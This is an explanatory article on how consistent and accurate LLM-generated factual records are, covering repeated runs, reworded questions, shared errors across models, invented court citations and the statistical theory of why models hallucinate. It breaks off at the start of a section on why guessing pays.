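While studying the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues asked the model for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It returned about 21 triples in 52 runs and about 38 in another 32. Software could not parse ten of the other answers, and the paper does not account for the remaining six. Together, the 52 shorter lists contained 79 different triples. The average overlap between these lists was 0.67, counting triples as the same only if their wording matched exactly.

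Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the whole materialization process instead of a single prompt. They used GPT-4.1-mini to generate small knowledge bases about ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares, ten times each at temperature zero. To compare two runs, they divided the number of entities found in both by the number found in either, a measure called Jaccard similarity:

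$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In their example, one run lists Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another lists Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Only one of the four distinct names appears in both lists, so the similarity is 0.25, even though both lists include the temple. The researchers therefore also counted two names as a match if their embeddings were nearly identical. Two thirds of the names in the first list and all of those in the second then have a match, for an average of 83%.

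| Topic | Entities per run | Exact overlap | Entities with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 69% |

The runs on each topic were similar in size but not in content. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but "variably expressed". Judging by their figures, though, different wording seems to explain only a small part of the variation. For two runs of equal size, an overlap of 0.33 means that half of each run's entities also appear in the other. Allowing for different names raises that share only to 58%. In one comparison, 1,060 Babylonian entities appeared in the first run but not the second, and only 152 of them had a close match there under another name. The matching test is strict and probably missed some matches, but many of the entities really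 were absent from the second run.

Materialization magnifies small differences because each answer determines the next prompts. If a run leaves out one entity, it can also miss everything that entity would have led to. The researchers examined 20 missing entities and found that this was the main reason they were missing. Individual records also varied. Hammurabi had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another, including the same 14. An entity called Celestial Bull had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight. Overlap was lowest for Babylonian entities that Wikidata lacks (0.22) and highest for the most popular quarter of entities (0.51).

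Raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed the overlap for Babylon, which was 0.32. So in this test, temperature zero did not make even identical requests repeatable. Rounding is a likely cause, because hardware that groups requests differently from run to run can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on the new choice.

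Keeping only what several runs have in common gives a more stable result. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a set and compared the result with two other sets of three, the share with a close match rose from 58% to 75%. But this tripled the cost and left only 564 to 689 entities, and they did not check whether the stable facts were more accurate.

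Averages are much more repeatable than individual records. In a later test, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models five times each, and each model's overall scores varied little. *A Framework for Assessing LLM Consistency in Knowledge Engineering*, by Saeedizade, Alharbi and colleagues, revisited 59 experiments from five studies that used language models to help build knowledge bases and similar resources. They repeated experiments, updated the models and swapped in different ones. The overall behaviour matched the original study in 81.4% of cases, although individual outputs varied. A single run may therefore be enough to estimate a model's accuracy over thousands of records, but not to show what it will return for a particular one.

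### Rewording the question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, the standard early test of whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. It contains 328 sentence patterns, such as the two about *Seinfeld* in the table above, covering 38 relations. For a fact with $n$ wordings, the researchers calculated the share of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings that produced the same answer.

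In the first GPTKB, for example, Hu and colleagues found the river Elbe under five names, including "River Elbe" and "Elbe River". Three of the entries gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Four of the ten possible pairs of entries agree, three on the first figure and one on the second, so the consistency is 40%.

BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61% of pairs. It answered 48% of the facts correctly in the original wording but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. The test limited the model to the possible answers for each relation, which made agreement easier. A baseline that always gave the relation's most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23% accurate, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model knows the facts.

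More recent models still change their answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks and found that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of the questions.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on differently worded versions of the same questions, with randomness turned off, and sorted each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% using the most common result across all wordings of each question. The most common result differed from the original one for 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The wordings produced a mixture of results for 30% of the questions. A small Qwen3 model had the same accuracy both ways on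 another set of questions, although the result changed for 23% of them.

These figures probably understate how often the answers changed, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". But some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. People who checked about 1,250 of them agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, so faulty rewordings could explain only some of the changes. In the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned first changed their answers less often, but they still changed some.

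Faghih and colleagues also found many questions that a model answered incorrectly in the original wording but correctly in at least one other wording. They interpret this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably, which is consistent with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found. But each additional wording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

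They then tried having each model write its own rewordings before answering. This raised GPT-4.1's score on a subset of SimpleQA from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. For Qwen3 8B, correct answers rose by only 1.3 points while wrong ones rose by 28 points, because the model attempted many questions it had previously declined.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, created a harder test by training a model to reword questions in ways that cause errors. They used only questions that the model under test had first answered correctly. A failure counted only if another language model judged that the rewording had kept the meaning. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The last column is a calculation of how many questions would fail at least once if each rewording had the same, independent chance of failure:

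| Model | Failed on one rewording | Failed on at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1% | 77.4% | 83% |

If each rewording had the same independent chance of causing a failure, GPT-5 would fail on at least one of five about 32% of the time ($1 - (1 - 0.073)^5$), but the actual figure was 13.3%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of questions, and most of its correct answers stayed correct under all five rewordings. With the small Qwen model, almost any correct answer could fail. A larger version of the rewording model raised GPT-5's failures to 8.3% on one rewording and 17.6% on at least one of five. Ordinary users don't choose their words to cause errors, so they should see fewer failures than these tests did.

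### Changing the setting

People often ask for several facts at once, as when they request a whole record instead of one field. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested how this affects accuracy. Their benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from Wikipedia, half of them popular and half obscure, with five questions each. A model answers each question separately, then answers a longer request that combines all five. For question $k$, $S_k$ is 1 if the short answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $L_k$ is the same for the long answer. The alignment score over $N$ questions is the share for which the two match:

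$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S_k = L_k].$$

Nearly all of the 16 open models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, scored between 73% and 78%, again with the software always taking the most likely token. These scores are high partly because two wrong answers count as a match, even if they differ. For one question, the correct answer was 264 to 241 BCE, and a model that gave 264 to 243 BCE in the short answer and 264 to 241 AD in the long one counted as aligned. Most of the models answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly, and all 16 got more questions wrong in both formats than right in both. A model that got 40% right in each format, with no connection between the two, would still score 52%.

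Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the increasing difficulty of handling several requests at once, though the later questions may also have been harder. Correct answers also tended to follow correct ones. After four correct answers in a row, a model got the fifth right 57% of the time, perhaps partly because some topics were easier than others. The decline is still a reason to request the important fields separately when a record has many fields.

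The language of the prompt matters even more. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon materialization in ten languages, and the number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian. They stopped the Italian run after 96 hours because it was still producing variants of existing names. After translation into English, the average overlap between languages was 0.06, compared with 0.33 between English runs. Translation must have introduced some of the differences, but even by the looser test, only 28% of entities had a close match.

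A model may also answer differently depending on who is asking. *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark of the same name. The researchers asked 19 models for five facts about each of 15 topics, repeating the requests as 100 invented personas with details such as age, sex and occupation. They scored how similar the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Across all models, answers about the job market were the least similar (0.79) and those about the leaders of the G7 countries the most similar (0.90).

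In one case, Gemma 3 4B told one persona that more and more people over 55 were working or looking for work. It told another that the share of people over 55 doing so had fallen sharply during the pandemic and had since been recovering. However, the benchmark can't show that the personas caused such differences, because the researchers didn't test how much the answers varied when the same persona asked 100 times. They would have varied somewhat, since the temperature was left at its default setting. Two lists of five facts about the job market can also differ without either being wrong. And two sentences that differ only in one number can have very similar embeddings, so a high similarity score doesn't rule out contradictions.

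### Facts that imply one another

Some facts determine others. If Ada is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ada. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, expresses such requirements as

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is a question, $g$ is a change to the question and $g'$ is the change that the answer should undergo. For a rewording, the answer should stay the same, so the rule becomes $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. If $g$ changes "Who is Ada married to?" to "Who is Ben married to?", the answer should change from Ben to Ada. The rule also covers new information. If a user tells the model that the couple have divorced, both answers should change.

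Ghosh and colleagues report that only 16% of spouse facts in GPTKB v1.5 appeared in both directions. Among the 20 most common relations of this kind, sibling had the highest rate, at 23%. In the first GPTKB, only about 8,000 of 318,000 spouse facts (2.5%) appeared in both directions. Of its 61,000 facts naming a parent company, only 6,000 had a matching fact that listed the subsidiary.

Some counterparts are missing because the materialization is incomplete, not because the model contradicted itself. The run behind v1.5 stopped after ten layers, so the model was never asked about a spouse who first appeared in the last layer. Software can also miss a counterpart if the two records use different names for the same person.

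Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse facts. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a false answer in 78%. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. The reversal curse is an equally plausible explanation, because it can affect even models that have learned the inverse relation. The sample also included only facts that the model had already failed to supply once, so the results are little evidence of how it would do on well-known couples. And since about a quarter of the triples in v1.5 were not true, some of the original spouse facts were probably false too.

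In a database, the designer can prevent such mismatches with a constraint, a rule that the system checks before it accepts a change. For example, a constraint could allow the table to contain the row (Ada, Ben) only if it also contains (Ben, Ada), so the system would reject any attempt to add or delete just one of them. Or the designer can store each marriage once and have queries search both columns, which leaves no second copy to keep consistent. A closed-book model has no constraint check between generating an answer and returning it.

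Software could later impose the same rule on GPTKB v1.5 by adding the reverse of every spouse fact, but false marriages would then also appear in both directions.

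## Why can generated answers agree with one another and still be false?

Consistency tests only compare statements with each other, so they can't detect false statements that agree. For example, two matching false records would satisfy a rule that every marriage must appear under both spouses. The tests can only show that at least one statement is false when they find a contradiction.

### An invented company that passes every check

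Suppose a closed-book model generates a record for Pellworth Optical, a lens maker in Leeds. The company is made up for this example, but its record satisfies all the rules that a careful database designer might set:

| Rule | Values in the record |
|---|---|
| The founding date is earlier than the first accounts | 3 March 1987 and 31 December 1987 |
| Sales by product add up to total sales | £3.1m + £1.4m + £0.5m = £5.0m |
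| Staff at each site add up to total staff | 31 + 11 = 42 |
| The postcode area matches the town | LS and Leeds |
| The director was an adult when appointed | Born 1969, appointed 2004 |

The database accepts the record because each rule only compares one field with another or with a list of permitted values. The designer could make it reject Pellworth by adding a rule that the company's number must appear in a copy of the official register of companies, but that rule needs data from outside the model.

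Models learn from real records, in which totals usually add up and postcodes match towns, so they tend to reproduce these patterns in invented records. In Zuo and colleagues' study, judges likewise scored simulated responses higher for consistency than for factuality.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how many errors a consistency check can miss. They showed 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time. One pair consisted of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a checker can detect this without doing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims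 that two models had both accepted. The check missed the rest because they involved no shared contradiction.

### One error and the details that follow from it

Generated statements often agree because each token depends on the ones already written. Suppose a firm was founded in 1987 but the model writes 1978. If it then gives the year of the firm's fortieth anniversary, it will probably write 2018, which fits the error, instead of 2027. When one error leads to others like this, it is called snowballing.

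When a model generates details to fit an earlier answer, their agreement with that answer is not evidence that it is true. Suppose four later details depend on the founding year, and the model independently makes each one fit the year it has written 95% of the time. All four then fit in $0.95^4$, or 81%, of records. This rate is the same whether the year is right or wrong, so a reader can't use the agreement to judge whether the year is right.

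Sok and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence that early tokens shape the rest of an answer. Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied the right first token and fell when they supplied a random one. Because they chose the token, question difficulty can't explain the difference. *Thinking to Recall* found a similar link between made-up facts in a model's reasoning and wrong final answers. Difficulty may explain part of that link, since a model is likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong on an obscure subject. In Fan and colleagues' example, a model wrote search results that included a film by the wrong director and then named that director's mother.

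Requesting each field in a separate prompt prevents this kind of snowballing, because the first answer is no longer in the model's input. Separate answers that agree are better evidence than a single long answer, but the model may still make the same mistake each time.

### The same wrong answer on every run

A model repeats an error when its weights link a question strongly to the wrong answer. Gemma 2, for example, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. A low temperature makes such an error look even more stable. If a wrong answer has a probability of 80% and the right one 20% at temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to 40%.

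In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) argued that a reliable model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They tested 26 models, all now outdated, on two sets of 3,000 questions. The answers to the first set were in Wikipedia, so the models had very probably seen them in training. The second set was about things the models couldn't have learned, such as a country's medal count at the 2028 Olympics or the birthplace of an invented person.

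For each answer $r$ to a question $q$, the researchers built 20 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the model's original answer, three similar alternatives and "unsure". The consistency score is the share in which the model picked its original answer again:

$$\text{Cons}(q,r) = \frac{\text{times the model picks } r}{20}.$$

Random choices would score 20%. The researchers averaged the scores separately for right and wrong answers. These are some of the results when the prompt included four worked examples:

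| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers, seen facts | Wrong answers, unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 57% | 20% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 86% | 50% | 13% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 93% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 62% | 35% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that larger models are more consistent even when they are wrong, including about unseen facts. The two Llama 3 models fit this conclusion, but for Llama 2 the consistency score on unseen facts fell between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some other averages are based on very few answers. Gemma Instruct 7B declined nearly all the questions about unseen facts, so its score of 30% comes from a single wrong answer.

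Models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.78. A user therefore can't pick the more truthful of two models by choosing the more consistent one.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Larger models are therefore wrong less often, but a larger share of their errors stay the same when the question is repeated.

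Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt instead of resampling. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different versions of a prompt lead a model to different answers to the same question, even though its overall accuracy hardly changes. For each question $q$, they measured the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt, $p_i$ and $p_j$, get the same answer from the model $G$:

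$$SC_q = \Pr\left[G(p_i(q)) = G(p_j(q))\right].$$

They counted an answer as stable if this value was at least 0.8 and as random otherwise, even if the usual prompt happened to produce the right answer. This separates stable errors from guesses that depend on the prompt.

Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. But reordering the answer options changed Llama 2's answers to about 60% of the questions and Llama 3's to 31%. One question concerned a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B switched between drugs as the order changed. The Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and the right answer was amoxicillin.

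Across the 16 models tested, errors on Med-HALT were mostly random, while those on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, were mostly stable. This difference may come partly from the method, because the researchers reordered the answer options for Med-HALT but only the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA, and the second change may have disturbed the models less. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the newest model was Llama 3 8B, so the proportions may not apply to current models writing free text.

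*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how often they made known medical mistakes. Among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to these mistakes. Within a single model, however, how consistently it applied a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes.

### False sources

A model can also give a false answer because the text it learned from or retrieved is false. To test this, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened skin around them. In 2024 they described it in a blog post and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) under the names of invented authors. A person could easily recognise the hoax, because the acknowledgements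 thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and the listed funder was the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how chatbots presented the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. The two chatbots agreed because their answers came from the same false preprints. A web search for the disease's name could have seemed to confirm those answers. An article in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints, which made it look as if a second source supported the claim. The journal retracted the article in March 2026.

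Some chatbots may have found the preprints through web search instead of learning about the disease in training, so the test doesn't show how many false pages it takes to change the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination also excludes repeating a false source.

### How much repeated agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence of truth only if it is more likely when the answers are true than when they are false. Suppose a model gives the right answer every time to a share $c$ of questions. On a share $s$, it gives the same wrong answer every time. On the remaining share $g$, it guesses afresh each time among $m$ equally likely wrong answers. If $k$ runs all give the same answer, the probability that it is true is

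$$P = \frac{c}{c + s + g/m^{\,k-1}}.$$

With $c = 70\%$ and $m = 10$, this gives:

| Identical answers | All errors are guesses | One third of errors are stable | All errors are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 70% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 87.3% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 87.5% | 70% |

Three matching answers are nearly conclusive if all errors are guesses, but a thousand are no better evidence than one if all errors are stable. In the middle column, which mixes the two kinds of error, more runs can never raise the probability that the answer is correct above 87.5%, because repetition exposes guesses but not stable errors.

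Zheng and colleagues' data show that a repeated answer can be only slightly more likely to be right. Of the questions about facts it had seen, Llama 3 Instruct 70B answered 58.1% correctly and 38.4% incorrectly, so 60% of its definite answers were right. Its consistency scores imply that if the model picks the same answer again in one of the multiple-choice questions, the probability that it is right rises only to 65%.

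Whether voting works also depends on how much the wrong answers vary. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 40% accurate, with eight correct answers among the 20 stored. Software draws nine of the 20 at random and takes the most common answer. This vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

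### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model helps if it makes different errors. Suppose two models judge false claims, and wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both accept as

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both accept 5%, and the first model catches none of the second one's errors.

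In tests, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe reading the models' hidden states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of this share, so each model's accuracy matters at least as much as its family.

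Other studies have found that models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

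Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Colombian one, which covers only questions that the models got wrong, with answer options that limited the possible errors. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model answered correctly, and their models wrote free text. For someone generating records, the lower figure is probably more relevant, though it comes from a single pair of models.

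Models may share errors because they learned from the same text, but the answer key can also be wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) checked four models against reference data on the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no items. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every item, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 difficult science questions. The models also shared some wrong answers that each gave with high confidence, but the sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

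### Invented references and court cases

References are a useful test because anyone can look them up. A legal citation can have plausible parties, a suitable year and a real court, and fit the argument it supports, even though the court has no record of the case.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

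Tools that retrieve real documents also make such errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates cover answers that misdescribe a real case as well as answers that invent one. Giordano and Razniewski's 2026 test measured invention more closely by using 100 made-up entities. GPT-5.4, working without retrieval, returned supposed facts about 22 of them.

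Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the fourth quarter's current pace, it would end at about 200, though recent decisions may take time to reach the database.

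Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem given the overall numbers. His count can't show what share of filings contain invented cases, because it doesn't include the total number of filings or the inventions that no court noticed.

A recent High Court case in London shows how well an invented source can fit with real law. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor's written decision to continue a prosecution referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*. Everyone involved later agreed that it doesn't exist. The court didn't explain how the citation arose, but it reportedly followed an internet search that returned AI-generated answers (Stenlund, 2026, *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom*).

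The three references agreed with one another, and several of the legal principles that the prosecutor attributed to *R v J* were uncontroversial. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but decided that it made no difference to the outcome. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009, but the claimant's lawyers replied that the principles weren't in that case either. Checking a citation therefore means finding the case and reading it to see whether it supports the claim. UNC Law Library describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

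## Why does a model invent a record when it has none?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai (of OpenAI), Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented answers to both main stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The researchers argue that pretraining makes some invention statistically unavoidable in a base model, and that post-training doesn't fully remove it because the usual tests reward guessing.

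### Facts that follow no pattern

The statistical argument comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a model that predicts text well must give such sentences some probability. But a sentence like this that the model generates itself will almost certainly be false, because no rule determines who ate what. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. The argument doesn't apply to systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

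The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with the same probability, on average. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a mismatch between these probabilities adds to the loss.

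A calibrated model invents more when its training text leaves out more facts. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is called the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model generates false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the singleton rate or higher.

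### From classifying statements to generating them

That proof covered only text generated without a prompt and left out replies such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues included prompts and such replies by comparing generation with a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or not.

Imagine a test in which half the answers are valid ones from real text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. Software looks up the probability that the model gives each answer and accepts the answer if this is above $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of wrong answers to the question. (If the number varies between questions, $K$ is the smallest.) If the model mislabels a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), the share of false answers when it generates text is

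$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta.$$

Here $k$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates the answers it would accept and how often those answers appear in real text.

The bound holds because each kind of labelling mistake corresponds to errors in generation. If the model accepts a false answer, it gives that answer a probability above $1/K$, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid answer and is calibrated, it must still generate the answers it rejects, taken together, as often as real text contains them. False answers far outnumber valid ones in that group, and none has a high probability, so most of what the model generates from it is false. The factor of two is needed because half the answers in the test are valid and half are false.

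For arbitrary facts, the revised version of the paper in the journal *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives a bound in terms of the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

This bound holds with at least 99% probability for a model trained on $N$ examples. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it, and that each answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text is imperfect or a fact can be worded in several ways. But when answers are not independent, related facts can help a model answer correctly. A surname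 may suggest a nationality, for example, so the bound applies better to birthdays than to nationalities.

### An example with birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Turing's method, about 20% of new questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthday isn't in the text.

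Suppose also that the model has memorised every birthday in the text, including those that appear only once. For a person whose birthday is not in the text, it can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. Its error rate is therefore $20\% \times 364/365$, or 19.9%.

The classification test gives nearly the same figure. With 364 wrong dates per person, the model accepts a date if its probability is above 1/364. The true birthdays of the missing people have a probability of 1/365, so the model wrongly rejects them. These rejections make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole, and the model makes no other mistakes. The bound doubles this 10% error rate to 20%, then subtracts $2/364$, or 0.5 points, because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model is calibrated, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is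 19.5%.

The formula with the singleton rate guarantees a slightly lower minimum error rate, 18.0%, because its third term subtracts another 1.5 points. If the text contained only a million birthdays, that term would grow to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum would fall to 7.7%, although the expected error rate would still be about 20%.

In this example the model makes no errors about the people it saw once, and their number serves only to indicate how many people are missing. A real model would also make errors about many of the people it saw once, since in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments models needed hundreds of exposures to store facts reliably.

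In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records at a time and varied how often the records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. The errors could stay below the singleton rate because the models also became less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%, and in larger, transformer-based models it helped significantly in six of eight set-ups.

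### Abstention and well-known facts

A model can avoid inventing records by abstaining, despite what the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests. Suppose the model in the birthday example replies "I don't know" about everyone missing from the training text. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because the model is no longer calibrated. The text always gives a date, but the model abstains on 20% of questions, so $\delta$ is 20% and the bound falls below zero.

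Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to write "I don't know" as often as the text does, but the people who wrote the text abstained when they lacked a fact, and the model may lack different facts.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, start from Kalai and Vempala's assumptions and show that any model that generates statements outside its training data will, with high probability, generate some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it doesn't account for anything a model could infer from what it has learned. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can always avoid errors by never answering, so what matters is how many questions it can still answer correctly.

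Errors about well-known facts are harder for the theory to explain. If every fact in a category appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the bound doesn't predict any errors. That fits capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. But most published articles also appear in many places, such as journals, library indexes and their authors' web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references.

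Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound doesn't rule out other causes, and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They compare this with counting letters, where DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds, probably because models process tokens instead of letters. The explanation is reasonable but vague, since almost any error could be blamed on "a poor model". A more specific cause is failure to recall stored facts, which Calderon and colleagues found was behind most errors in the strongest models.

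### Why guessing pays

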